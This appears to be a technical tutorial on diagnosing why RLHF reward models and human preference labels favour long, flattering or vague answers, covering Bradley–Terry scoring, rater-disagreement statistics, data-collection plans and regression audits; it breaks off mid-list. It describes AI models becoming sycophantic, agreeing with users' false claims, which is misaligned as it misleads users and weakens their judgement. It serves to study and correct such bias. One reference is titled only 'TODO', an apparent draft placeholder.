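# Telling reward model bias apart from genuine disagreement among annotators

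## Preference labels, reward models and five reasons they may favour long, flattering or hedged answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to write answers that the second model scores highly. Developers use RLHF to train for qualities that nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as clarity or tact. As a side effect, models often write more than the question needs, agree with users' mistakes, or make statements too general to be wrong.

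People usually blame the second model, the reward model, and sometimes they are right. But the annotators whose choices it learned from may themselves like long answers, or only some of them may, or they may have had no preference and picked an answer only because they were required to. Each of these cases needs a different fix.

### From a choice to a score

A preference label records which of two answers to a prompt a rater judged better. In *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, Lambert gives the example of a prompt asking for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One answer gives the cause as Rayleigh scattering, in which air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other trails off into "basically just physics". The rater marks the first answer as chosen and the second as rejected.

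Raters may be paid workers from a data vendor, product users who occasionally see two answers side by side, or visitors to public comparison sites such as Arena. Rating scales vary too. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and the eight-point scale of Anthropic's early work, which has no midpoint, so a rater with no preference must still choose an answer. Developers usually discard the gradations and keep only which answer won. The label is also relative, so an answer can win even when both are wrong.

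A reward model is typically a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the score, in place of the next word. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects scores to choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 1.0. The formula uses only the gap between the scores, here 1, and gives A a 73% chance of winning. Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's recorded choice. That penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Minimising the average penalty moves the gap towards the value that matches the observed split between labels. So if 73 of every 100 labels favour the longer answer, and the answers in each pair differ in no other way,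 longer answers end up scoring about one point higher.

The formula gives each answer one score and has no term for the rater. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert lists some of the factors that affect this score: honesty, tone, length and taste, as well as the rater's psychology, culture and interface.

### From a score to a model's behaviour

Developers can use the scores without any retraining by drawing several answers from the language model and keeping the one with the highest score (best-of-N selection). They can also use reinforcement learning to train the model to give higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

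*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how reinforcement learning and best-of-N sampling affect a trait such as flattery. In the idealised case, reinforcement learning multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by exp(β × score), where β is how hard the developer optimises, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose a model flatters in 20% of its answers, and flattering answers always score one point more than plain ones. The share of flattering answers rises to 40% at β = 1 and 83% at β = 3. Best-of-N keeps the highest-scoring of N answers, so only the order of the scores matters. With four draws, the flattering share is 59% however small the gap in scores.

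Their general result is that optimisation makes a trait more common when it is over-represented among high-scoring answers. Optimisation amplifies a skew in the scores but does not create it, so a diagnosis has to start with the labels and the reward model. Small skews deserve attention too. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight skew towards length in the preference data.

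### Verbosity, flattery and hedging

A lean is a tendency, in labels or in a reward model, to favour answers with a given feature. The definitions of the three features here follow *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), with small changes. Verbosity is length that adds no information. Flattery, which the literature calls sycophancy, is agreement or praise beyond what the facts support. Hedging here means vagueness, or making many broad claims where a few specific ones would answer the question. The example answers below are invented.

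| Feature | Question | Plain answer | Answer with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | At what temperature does water boil at sea level? | 100 °C. | Boiling is a fascinating process. At sea level, which is to say under normal atmospheric pressure, water will begin to boil once its temperature reaches 100 °C. |
| Flattery | I walk ten minutes a week, so my heart is covered, right? | It's a start, but guidelines recommend about 150 minutes. | Absolutely! You clearly know your body, and that routine is ideal. |
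| Hedging | How does exercise lower the risk of diabetes? | Working muscles take up blood sugar, and training makes cells respond better to insulin. | Exercise can affect many aspects of health, which may play a role in various conditions. |

Vagueness differs from stated uncertainty. "I'm not sure, but I think it is 1648" expresses doubt but gives a specific answer. Reward models can be biased in opposite directions on the two. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models and found that all of them favoured a wrong answer stated flatly over the same answer preceded by an admission of doubt. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured vague answers far more than people did. An auditor who measures both by counting words like "perhaps" could miss these biases because they could cancel out.

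The direction of length bias also varies between reward models. On school mathematics problems, Fein and colleagues found that an older reward model favoured padded solutions, while several newer ones penalised padding so heavily that they sometimes ranked a concise wrong solution above a wordy correct one.

### Five places a lean can come from

*Model-added bias* is how much more a reward model favours a feature than raters do when the feature is isolated. Bharadwaj and colleagues isolated each feature by having a language model rewrite an answer so that two versions differed mainly in that feature, such as vagueness. They compared the preferences of four reward models with the majority vote of three people. On vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the cases. Across the five features studied, the correlation between having the feature and being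 preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for reward models.

Such a gap need not come from the labels. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models from the same developer that were trained on the same preference data but built on different language models. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the model built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest. Because the preference data was the same, this difference cannot come from the raters.

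*Shared rater bias* is a bias that most raters have in the same direction, so it is present in the labels and an accurate reward model will learn it. The most likely example is a preference for flattery. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which 2,405 people read replies from an AI system, or chatted with one, about a conflict with another person. Participants whose AI system took their side rated its replies as better and trusted it more, even after the analysis controlled for demographics and other traits. Their 2025 preprint of the same title reports a gain of about 9% in rated quality. Because each participant saw only one kind of reply, these averages make a widespread preference for flattery plausible but do not show how many individuals have it. Flattery may also have less effect on paid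 raters who are judging replies about someone else's conflict.

Raters can also want different things. A *stable rater difference* is one that persists when each person judges the same or equivalent pairs again. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found raters split over two answers to the question of whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. A 356-word answer went through a list of factors, while a 53-word answer left the choice to personal taste. Zhang and colleagues attribute the split to how much detail each rater likes, but only a retest could show whether these raters would split the same way again. If 60% of raters always want the long version and 40% always want the short one, the merged labels show a mild preference for length that no individual rater has.

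An *unstable response* is a label that the same rater would not reliably give again. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) report in *Position* that one rater scored the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a routine greeting in return, 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Those scores don't seem to express any preference. Purely random labels would only weaken whatever preference the rest of the data shows, but people without a settled view tend to form one on the spot from whatever stands out, such as length. Inconsistent raters can also differ systematically from consistent ones. In a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the raters judged prompts about 13 points less harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the more consistent half.

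Finally, raters who agree on what makes a good answer may still interpret the task differently. An *underspecified prompt* has several valid readings. Zhang and colleagues give the example "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One answer describes a robust and scalable server in first-person prose, and the other shows a database command prompt ready for input. Raters who wanted a simulation will choose the command prompt, while those who wanted a character sketch will choose the prose. If the prose reading produces longer answers across many such prompts, the labels will seem to show that raters prefer length.

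### Apportioning the lean

All of these sources can affect the same dataset, so a diagnosis is most useful when it estimates how much each contributes. Suppose a reward model favours the longer answer in 70 of 100 controlled pairs, and people choose it in 58. The model adds roughly 12 percentage points of bias, and the other 8 points above an even split come from the raters.

Those 8 points also need to be divided among possible causes. All raters might lean slightly towards length, or 16 raters in 100 might always choose the longer answer while the other 84 split evenly, which also gives 58. If a quarter of the labels were coin tosses, the rest would favour length by about 61 to 39, so the coin tosses would be masking part of the lean. The sources also interact, since the reward model may exaggerate a mild preference for length already present in the labels. The shares are therefore estimates,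 and some will have wide margins of error.

### When the feature is part of the quality

A longer answer may win because it contains more of what the user asked for. *JudgmentBench* (2026), a comparison of ways to grade written work, deliberately varies the quality of its answers, and the better ones are also much longer. The paper warns that its estimated effect of length on choices is not necessarily bias.

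Agreement can also be a merit. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) use "sycophancy" only for agreement that the situation does not warrant, because a user who is right should be told so. In two of the three preference datasets they examined, the chosen answer to a valid factual claim was more often the more agreeable of the pair, by about 14 percentage points. Presumably much of that margin comes from raters rewarding correct answers. Stating doubt can be a merit too. Fein and colleagues argue that a reward model should rank a hesitant wrong answer above a confident wrong one.

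*Reward Bias Substitution* cites experiments in which two methods of removing length bias more than doubled the reward model's failures on prompts where raters wanted the longer answer. Controlled pairs help, but if the longer version adds only padding, they measure a preference for padding and don't show whether people want more detail.

### Where a lean comes from and whether to follow it

Suppose every test shows that nearly all raters prefer the flattering answer and still prefer it a month later. The preference is then real and sincere, and the reward model predicts it accurately, but a developer still has good reason to reject it. In the live-chat experiment by Cheng and colleagues, participants who talked with the flattering system came away more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to repair the conflict. Many people would presumably not endorse that effect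 on themselves. Lambert cites the economist Albert Hirschman's point that people have preferences about their own preferences, and a single click between two answers does not record those.

So where a tendency comes from is a factual question, separate from the normative question of whether to train on it. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) shows one way to separate the two. Its reward model adds up points for named behaviours. When fitted to labels from a Gemma language model, it gave sycophancy a positive weight, although the written principles behind those labels discourage sycophancy. A second version of the reward model allows undesirable behaviours only zero or negative weight, so it cannot learn to reward sycophancy from any labels.

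A reward model that penalises flattery more heavily than raters do has model-added bias by definition, but its developer may still want to keep that bias. A stable split among raters over length raises no comparable worry about harm, so it may be sensible to give each user the length they prefer.

The choice of remedy needs both answers, and the factual work comes first:

1. Collect labels that record who gave each one, with some pairs going to several raters and some going to the same rater twice.
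2. Measure how far the human labels favour the feature among answers of similar quality.
3. Compare the reward model with people on controlled pairs.
4. Compare raters with one another, and check that they read the prompt the same way.
5. Retest the same raters.
6. Fit models that allow for several kinds of rater.
7. Decide which parts of the lean to follow, and choose the remedy for the rest.

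## Why pooled labels cannot settle the question, and what data to collect instead

Each entry in a typical preference dataset contains a prompt, the answer a rater chose and the answer they rejected. It doesn't record who the rater was, whether they would make the same choice again, or whether the difference mattered to them. You can train a reward model on these pooled labels, but you can't use them to find out why raters seem to favour longer answers, even if you collect more.

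### Three populations with the same labels

Imagine three populations of raters who compare a longer and a shorter answer to each of many prompts. In all three, raters choose the longer answer in 60% of the comparisons.

In the *noisy raters* population, each rater independently picks the longer answer with probability 0.6 on every prompt. In the *two camps* population, 60% of raters always pick the longer answer and 40% always pick the shorter one. In the *mixed prompts* population, the raters all agree on every prompt, and they pick the longer answer on 60% of prompts and the shorter one on the other 40%.

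When 60% of the labels pooled over prompts favor the longer answer, the Bradley–Terry model scores it higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in every case. Yet a developer should respond differently to each case. The noisy raters all mildly prefer longer answers, while the two camps want different lengths, so no single length suits both. With mixed prompts, the language model needs to learn which questions call for a long answer.

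Two measurements distinguish the populations: how often one rater makes the same choice when shown the same pair twice (repeat agreement), and how often two raters make the same choice on the same pair (between-rater agreement). A noisy rater picks the longer answer twice with probability 0.6 × 0.6 and the shorter answer twice with probability 0.4 × 0.4, so repeat agreement is 0.52. Between-rater agreement for two noisy raters is also 0.52.

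| | Noisy raters | Two camps | Mixed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer wins | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Pooled score gap | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Repeat agreement | 0.52 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Between-rater agreement | 0.52 | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| Difference | 0 | 0.48 | 0 |

Both measurements are needed, because repeat agreement is the same for the two camps as for the mixed prompts, and between-rater agreement is the same for the noisy raters as for the two camps.

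### Why the difference measures stable disagreement

Take one pair of answers, and let p be the probability that a given rater picks the longer one. This probability may vary from rater to rater. Averaging over raters,

repeat agreement = mean of [p² + (1 − p)²] = 1 − 2 × mean(p) + 2 × mean(p²)

Two raters drawn at random from the same pool agree with probability

between-rater agreement = mean(p)² + (1 − mean(p))² = 1 − 2 × mean(p) + 2 × mean(p)²

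Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

repeat agreement − between-rater agreement = 2 × [mean(p²) − mean(p)²] = 2 × variance of p across raters

Averaging both sides over pairs gives the figure for a whole dataset. For the two camps, p is 1 for 60% of raters and 0 for the rest, so the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and twice that is the 0.48 in the table. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove the same identity with labels coded as +1 and −1. That coding makes the variance four times as large, so their formula multiplies it by 1/2 instead of 2.

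When raters are less sharply split, the difference between repeat agreement and between-rater agreement is much smaller. If half the raters pick the longer answer 80% of the time and the other half pick it 40% of the time, the longer answer still wins 60% of comparisons overall. Repeat agreement is then 0.60 and between-rater agreement is 0.52, a difference of 0.08.

An auditor can misuse the identity in two ways. One is to estimate between-rater agreement from the overall win rate instead of pair by pair. In the mixed prompts population, this gives 0.52 instead of the true 1.0, and the auditor wrongly concludes that there are two camps. The other is to ignore that raters may remember their earlier choices. The derivation assumes that a rater's two judgements are independent, given that rater's p. If noisy raters remember and repeat their earlier choice 30% of the time, their repeat agreement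 rises from 0.52 to 0.66, and the formula gives a variance of 0.07 when the true variance is zero.

### What a reward model recovers from triplets

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that the only preference information in triplets is the share of comparisons each answer wins, for each prompt and pair of answers. Training a reward model in the usual way brings its predicted shares as close as possible to the real ones, with more weight on pairs that appear more often. If some set of scores reproduces every share, and the reward model is flexible enough to represent those scores, then training on unlimited data recovers the shares exactly. Otherwise, it produces the closest fit.

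A reward model reads the prompt, so it can learn that some prompts call for longer answers. An auditor who has several labels on each pair can see this directly, because the votes on each pair in the mixed prompts population are unanimous. The noisy raters and the two camps are harder to tell apart, because both populations split 60–40 on every pair, so a perfect reward model would learn identical scores from them.

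A bad fit to the Bradley–Terry model is a reason to look for the two camps, but it does not prove they exist. Suppose each prompt has a short, a medium and a long answer, and the longer answer wins 60% of the time in every pairing, at odds of 1.5 to 1. Under Bradley–Terry these odds multiply, so the long answer should beat the short one at 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time, but it wins only 60%. With equal numbers of each comparison, the closest fit predicts 57% for neighbouring lengths and 63% for long against short. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that a mixture of raters who each follow Bradley–Terry does not, in general, follow it as a group. But noisy raters who pick the longer answer 60% of the time, however much longer it is, produce the same misfit.

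An answer's win share also combines how many raters favour it with how strongly they favour it. Suppose that for 60% of raters the longer answer scores 2 points higher, so they pick it 88% of the time, and for the other 40% it scores 4 points lower, so they pick it 2% of the time. The longer answer wins 54% of the votes, although its average score is 0.4 points lower. Shirali and colleagues prove that when raters differ in this way, anonymous labels are not enough to determine which answer has the higher average score. Estimators in a broad class that covers most practical learning methods cannot recover the variance between raters from these labels either.

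Knowing that two labels came from the same person is enough to estimate that variance, even if the labels concern different pairs. Shirali and colleagues train a model to predict how often one rater would make both of two given choices, then apply it to two choices about the same pair. The estimate is only as good as the model's generalisation to that case, so it is safer to have raters label the same pair more than once.

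Ranking answers by average score takes more repeats than detecting that raters differ. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) study how to rank language models by average score across users and tasks. They find that the number of repeats needed for each user and task grows with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average score between two models, and that no method can do better in the worst case. Halving Δ therefore adds a fixed number of repeats. The obvious method is to estimate the scores for each user and task within their known limits and then average them. This takes about four times as many repeats, because estimates from few repeats are biased.

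### Indifference hidden by a forced choice

The discussion so far has assumed that every rater has some preference, however weak. Saravanan and colleagues also allow for raters who have no preference, or cannot compare the two answers, but must still choose one. They describe each pair of answers by three quantities: the net preference (the share of judgements that favour the longer answer minus the share that favour the shorter), the stable variance between raters, and the share of judgements with no preference. They assume that a rater with no preference is equally likely to choose either answer.

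Saravanan and colleagues prove that pooled two-way labels determine the net preference but, unless the vote is unanimous, not the share of judgements with no preference or the variance of p across raters. They also work out the full range of possibilities that remain. For a 60–40 vote, the share with no preference could be anything from 0 to 80%, and the variance could be anything from 0, as with the noisy raters, to 0.24, as with the two camps. At 80%, one judgement in five is a real preference for the longer answer, and the rest are coin tosses. If two explanations in this range call for different remedies, any test that uses only pooled labels will be wrong at least half the time under at least one of them.

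Asking raters to label the same pair again rules out some explanations for their disagreement, but more than one can remain. In the milder split above, half the raters picked the longer answer 80% of the time and half picked it 40% of the time, which gave a repeat agreement of 0.60 and a between-rater agreement of 0.52. Both figures would be the same if 20% of raters always picked the longer answer and the other 80% chose at random. Nobody would then prefer short answers, whereas half the raters in the milder split tend to. A tie button would separate the two cases, since the 80% who choose at random would use it and nobody in the milder split would.

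Assuming that indifferent raters flip a fair coin is optimistic, since they may favor the longer answer instead. Suppose 40% of raters want the shorter answer, and the other 60% don't care and pick the longer one. The longer answer then wins 60% of the votes, even though every rater with a preference wants the shorter one. Unless we know how indifferent raters choose, we can't even infer the net preference from pooled labels.

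### Choosing among three answers

In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) examine which labels would reveal raters' hidden types. They assume that a rater scores an answer by adding up its features, each multiplied by a personal weight. If each rater only makes one choice between two answers, even an unlimited number of raters is not enough to reveal the types. When half the raters have the same weights as the other half but with the signs reversed, every pair splits 50–50. For example, a population split evenly between people who love length and people who hate it gives the same labels as one in which nobody cares about length.

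Now suppose each rater picks the best of a short, a medium and a long answer, with lengths coded as −1, 0 and +1. Half the raters put a weight of +2 on length and the other half −2. A rater who prefers longer answers picks the long one 87% of the time, the medium one 12% and the short one 2%. For a rater who prefers shorter answers, the long and short percentages are swapped. Raters therefore choose the medium answer 12% of the time overall, compared with 33% if nobody cared about length.

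Chidambaram and colleagues restate a theorem from econometrics, by which one choice among three or more options from each of infinitely many raters is enough to recover the whole distribution of weights. The theorem has four assumptions besides the additive scores:

- Choices follow the logit formula, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two options.
- Extreme weights are rare enough.
- The features of the answers vary continuously in every direction around zero.
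- The answers a rater sees are unrelated to that rater's weights.

An auditor can guarantee the last of these by assigning answers at random. The third is harder to satisfy with written answers, because it is hard to vary length, tone and accuracy freely and independently.

The practical gain in their experiment was modest. They simulated raters of three personality types, two of them exact opposites, and took one choice from each rater. Having raters choose among three options instead of two raised accuracy for the opposed types from 52% and 55% to 58% for both, but lowered it for the third type from 65% to 63%. Models trained with knowledge of each rater's type reached 71% to 77%.

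*Comparison-Based Choices* (2017) describes the compromise effect, in which people choose an option more often when it lies between two others than when it is an extreme. If annotators choose among a short, a medium and a long answer, this effect could raise the medium answer's share and hide a real split over length. An auditor who uses three answers should avoid lining them up from short to long.

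Many two-way choices by the same rater can also reveal that rater's weights, if the pairs are varied enough. The number of choices needed grows with the number of weights, so Chidambaram and colleagues consider this approach impractical for a realistic reward model, which has a great many weights. An audit of length, flattery and hedging has only three, so two-way labels linked by rater are probably the easier option.

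### A collection plan

An auditor can keep ordinary labels as the main source and collect richer data only on a smaller calibration set, as Saravanan and colleagues suggest.

| What to collect | What it makes it possible to estimate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rater identifiers | Each rater's own lean across many pairs | Little money, but privacy safeguards and the data vendor's cooperation |
| Several raters on each pair | Between-rater agreement, and how preferences vary by prompt | Fewer distinct prompts for the same budget |
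| Repeated pairs | Repeat agreement, and so the stable variance between raters | One more label per repeat, a delay, and keeping the same raters |
| A tie option | The share of judgements with no preference | Fewer decisive labels for training |
| Randomised and recorded order | The preference for length, free of any habit of clicking on one side | A small change to the software |
| Stated reasons | Whether raters read the prompt in the same way | Raters' time on every label that asks for one |

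Rater identifiers can be random codes, but auditors need them recorded when the labels are collected, because they can't be reconstructed later. They are useful only if each rater gives enough labels. The standard error on one rater's rate of choosing the longer answer is about 10 percentage points with 25 labels and about 5 with 100. Public comparison sites collect far fewer labels per rater. Aiyer and Shao cite an early release of Chatbot Arena data with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Auditors should also assign pairs to raters at random. Otherwise, a rater who gets mostly simple factual questions will look like someone who dislikes length.

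**Repeated pairs** are necessary even when every label has a rater identifier. Suppose each rater firmly prefers the longer answer on 60% of prompts and the shorter on 40%, but which prompts these are varies independently between raters. Every rater's overall rate is 60% and between-rater agreement is 0.52, just as with the noisy raters. Only the repeat agreement of 1.0 shows that their preferences are settled.

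The tie option works best as two buttons, one for "equally good" and one for "I can't compare these", because, as Saravanan and colleagues show, a single button gives only the combined total. It also helps to have one group of raters judge the pairs with the buttons and another group judge the same pairs without them. Suppose that with the buttons, 30% of raters choose the longer answer, 30% choose the shorter and 40% declare a tie, while without them, 60% choose the longer. If the buttons change nothing else, the raters with no preference must be picking the longer answer three times out of four, and they account for the whole lean toward longer answers.

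Training can also use ties. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) extends the Bradley–Terry model to include them. Finer scales, such as "slightly better" and "much better", are less certain to help. In the simulations reported in *When Less Is More* (2025), ranking items by a simple count of wins reached the true order faster with two-way choices than with graded ones.

**The order of the answers** should be random each time a pair appears, including when the same rater sees it again. Suppose raters always click on the left-hand answer. If the order is random across raters but stays the same when a rater sees the pair again, repeat agreement is 1.0 and between-rater agreement is 0.5, which looks like two firmly opposed camps. Drawing a new order for every showing lowers repeat agreement to 0.5 and removes the difference. Random order doesn't correct for raters who click on the longer answer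 by default, so the tie buttons are still needed.

**Stated reasons** can help show why raters disagree, which none of the agreement figures can do. Saravanan and colleagues point out that a stable difference between raters may come from different values, different grading standards or different readings of the task. If raters split over the PostgreSQL prompt because they read it differently, and still do so next month, they will look like two groups with different tastes. Asking "What did you think the user wanted?" can reveal the different readings. It is best to ask after raters choose, so that the question doesn't influence the choice, and on only some of the pairs. The replies are only raters' own accounts, and someone drawn to a padded answer may sincerely call it more complete.

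### How much data is enough

A workable calibration set might have 600 pairs. Four raters judge each pair without tie buttons (2,400 labels), one of the four judges it again later (600), and two more raters judge it with the buttons (1,200). The total is 4,200 labels, enough to label 4,200 different pairs once each. The standard error of the difference between repeat and between-rater agreement would be about 0.02, so even the milder split's difference of 0.08 would be detectable. The error will be larger if a few raters supply most of the labels.

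This is enough to diagnose the dataset as a whole but not individual pairs. Saravanan and colleagues give sample sizes that guarantee a correct decision about whether to treat disagreement on a pair as noise, a stable difference or a lack of preference. Their formula requires about 3,800 repeats and 15,000 ordinary labels for a 95% guarantee on a single pair, even if the variance and the share of ties are both 0.2 away from the decision thresholds on their scale. The guarantee is conservative, but no audit could collect nearly that many labels for every pair.

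Averaging over pairs can hide where raters disagree and how strongly. An average variance of 0.04 could mean that, on every prompt, half the raters mildly prefer longer answers and half mildly prefer shorter ones. It could also mean that raters form two opposed camps on one prompt in six and don't differ on the rest. Auditors should therefore group prompts by type before collecting the labels, with enough pairs in each group to calculate the difference separately.

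## Measuring how far the human labels themselves favour a feature

The simplest way to measure how far labels favour a feature is to count how often annotators prefer the answer with more of it. But longer answers tend to be more complete, and agreeable answers are often right, so a raw count also reflects preferences for completeness and correctness. Auditors usually separate these preferences with regression, and the result depends heavily on how they code the answers.

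### The regression

An auditor starts by coding the feature in both answers of every pair. A word count will do for length. Flattery and hedging need a grader, usually a language model following written definitions, and people should check a sample of its verdicts. The grader can code each pair as +1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B does, and 0 if they are level. The auditor then fits a logistic regression to the raters' choices:

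P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b × feature difference + c × control differences)))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the score gap split into separate terms. The coefficient b is the number of points the feature adds to the gap. If A is always the answer on the left, the constant a captures any tendency to pick that side. When a is zero and b is 0.41, and two answers match on all the controls, annotators prefer the one with more of the feature 60% of the time.

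The most important controls are correctness, the model that wrote each answer, and topic. Correctness enters as the difference between the two answers, as the feature does. Each model gets its own term, coded +1 if it wrote A and −1 if it wrote B, so that a strong model's wins aren't attributed to length just because its answers are wordy. Topic is the same for both answers, so its difference is always zero. The auditor can instead let b vary by topic, which shows whether raters like length in travel advice but not in answers to factual questions.

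Controls can also remove too much of the preference being measured. If one model wrote nearly all the long answers, the term for that model will account for most of the preference for length. Controlling for completeness leaves only a preference for padding, which is not enough to predict what a reward model will learn.

### Correlated features

Suppose raters care only about correctness. One answer in every pair is correct, raters choose it 80% of the time, and it is the longer answer in 80% of pairs. The longer answer then wins 68% of comparisons (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and a regression on length alone gives a coefficient of 0.75. Adding correctness to the regression reduces the length coefficient to zero, its true value.

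A control measured with error removes only part of the confounding. If the grader marks the wrong answer as correct in a random fifth of these pairs, the length coefficient comes out at 0.59. That is equivalent to a 64% win rate for the longer answer, so the auditor reports a length bias that no rater has. Collecting more labels won't help, because the error is in how correctness is coded. The grader's error rate is worth measuring, so that the auditor can work out how large a false coefficient it could produce.

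### Why length is hard

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), the starting point for much of the later work on length, reports how often the preferred answer was the longer one in three datasets. It was longer in 55.7% of comparisons in WebGPT, a set of long answers to open questions, 59.6% in a set of technical answers from Stack Exchange, and 63.1% in a set of synthetic dialogues. Only the WebGPT labels come from people hired to compare answers. The Stack Exchange labels come from upvotes, and a program produced the synthetic ones by prompting a model for better and worse replies. The paper's only direct evidence from raters is therefore the WebGPT figure, which is less than six points above 50% and doesn't control for quality.

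The reward models appeared to favour length much more strongly than the labels did. For WebGPT, the average correlation between length and score among eight answers to the same prompt was 0.72. That does not by itself prove that the reward model exaggerated the raters' preference, because a model that had learned only a 55.7% preference for the longer answer would rank answers perfectly by length, with score gaps of just 0.23 points. A correlation measures how consistently scores follow length, while the share of labels measures how strongly raters favour it.

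In *JudgmentBench*, regression can't separate a preference for length from a preference for quality, because the two almost always varied together. Practising lawyers compared answers to 30 legal tasks, and the researchers had prompted a language model to write each answer at one of three quality levels. The lawyers chose the answer of higher intended quality 66.9% of the time, but that answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs.

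The researchers therefore kept each excellent answer and had the model rewrite the weaker one to be longer by about as much as it had been shorter. If the excellent answer had 1,000 words and the weaker one 600, the new target was 1,400. Twelve of the original lawyers then judged 300 of the revised pairs. The excellent answer won 43.7% of these comparisons, down from 70.3% for the same pairs before the rewrite.

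To divide the original advantage, the researchers assumed that being longer had helped the excellent answer exactly as much as being shorter later hurt it. Writing Q for the contribution of everything else and L for that of length, in percentage points,

before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3

after: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

which gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. Length therefore goes with 13.3 of the 20.3 points above chance, or about 66%. With only twelve lawyers, the 95% interval for that share runs from about 44% to 94%.

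The 66% may overstate the bias, because rewriting a weak answer at more than twice its length could have added useful analysis. If that improvement won the weaker answers 5 more comparisons in 100, L would be 10.8 points and the share 53%. If the rewriting instead added repetition that the lawyers disliked, the true share would be higher than 66%.

The original comparisons also show that the way length is coded can hide its effect. When the researchers sorted pairs by word-count gap, the better answer won 64%, 67%, 71% and 66% of the time from the smallest gaps to the largest, with no significant trend. An auditor who tested only the size of the gap would have concluded that length hardly mattered. The lawyers may have responded to which answer was longer, but little to how much longer it was. It is therefore safer to try several codings, including a simple +1 or −1 for which answer is longer,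 and to include pairs in which the shorter answer is better.

### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported the corresponding early result for flattery in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons published by Anthropic, and had GPT-4 compare the answers on 23 features such as truthfulness and empathy. A regression on those features correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out labels, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data. Any single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by at most about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness was also among them in the main analysis, and the ranking changed with the set-up.

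Sharma and colleagues used two features for matching the user's beliefs, one for beliefs the user had stated and one for beliefs the user had implied. The two estimated coefficients were negatively correlated, which happens when the data determine the combined effect more precisely than the separate effects, so they reported only the combined effect. An auditor with separate codes for praise, agreement and warmth may also have to report a combined effect.

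A second experiment tested whether people can spot a persuasive error. Five crowdworkers compared each pair of answers to a user who had stated a misconception. One answer corrected the user and explained why, while the other agreed with the user and was the one the researchers selected as the most convincing of 4,096 attempts. The crowdworkers tended to prefer the correction, though less reliably on harder misconceptions. They had not written the prompts and had no internet access, so their mistakes are better evidence that they were unsure of the facts than that they enjoyed being agreed with.

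Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded the user's claim as well as the answers, which let them separate agreement with true beliefs from agreement with false ones. The 2023 regression did not make this distinction. Their measure is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer is more agreeable, minus the share in which it is less agreeable. In all three datasets, the most common result was a tie.

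| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

All figures are percentage points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak overall and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. This fits HH-RLHF well. But in Chatbot Arena, the largest margin in the table is for invalid moral claims, where agreement does the most damage. As the claims became more consequential, the margin rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena and fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. An overall figure of 8 or 10 points is therefore weak evidence of whether a dataset will teach a model to endorse mistakes.

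### Finding features nobody thought to code

All of these studies began with a list of features. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, instead let the data suggest the list. Their method has three steps:

1. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers subtract one answer's list from the other's. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that re-expresses this difference using 32 features, of which only about four are active for a typical pair. A feature is positive when answer A has more of it and negative when B does.
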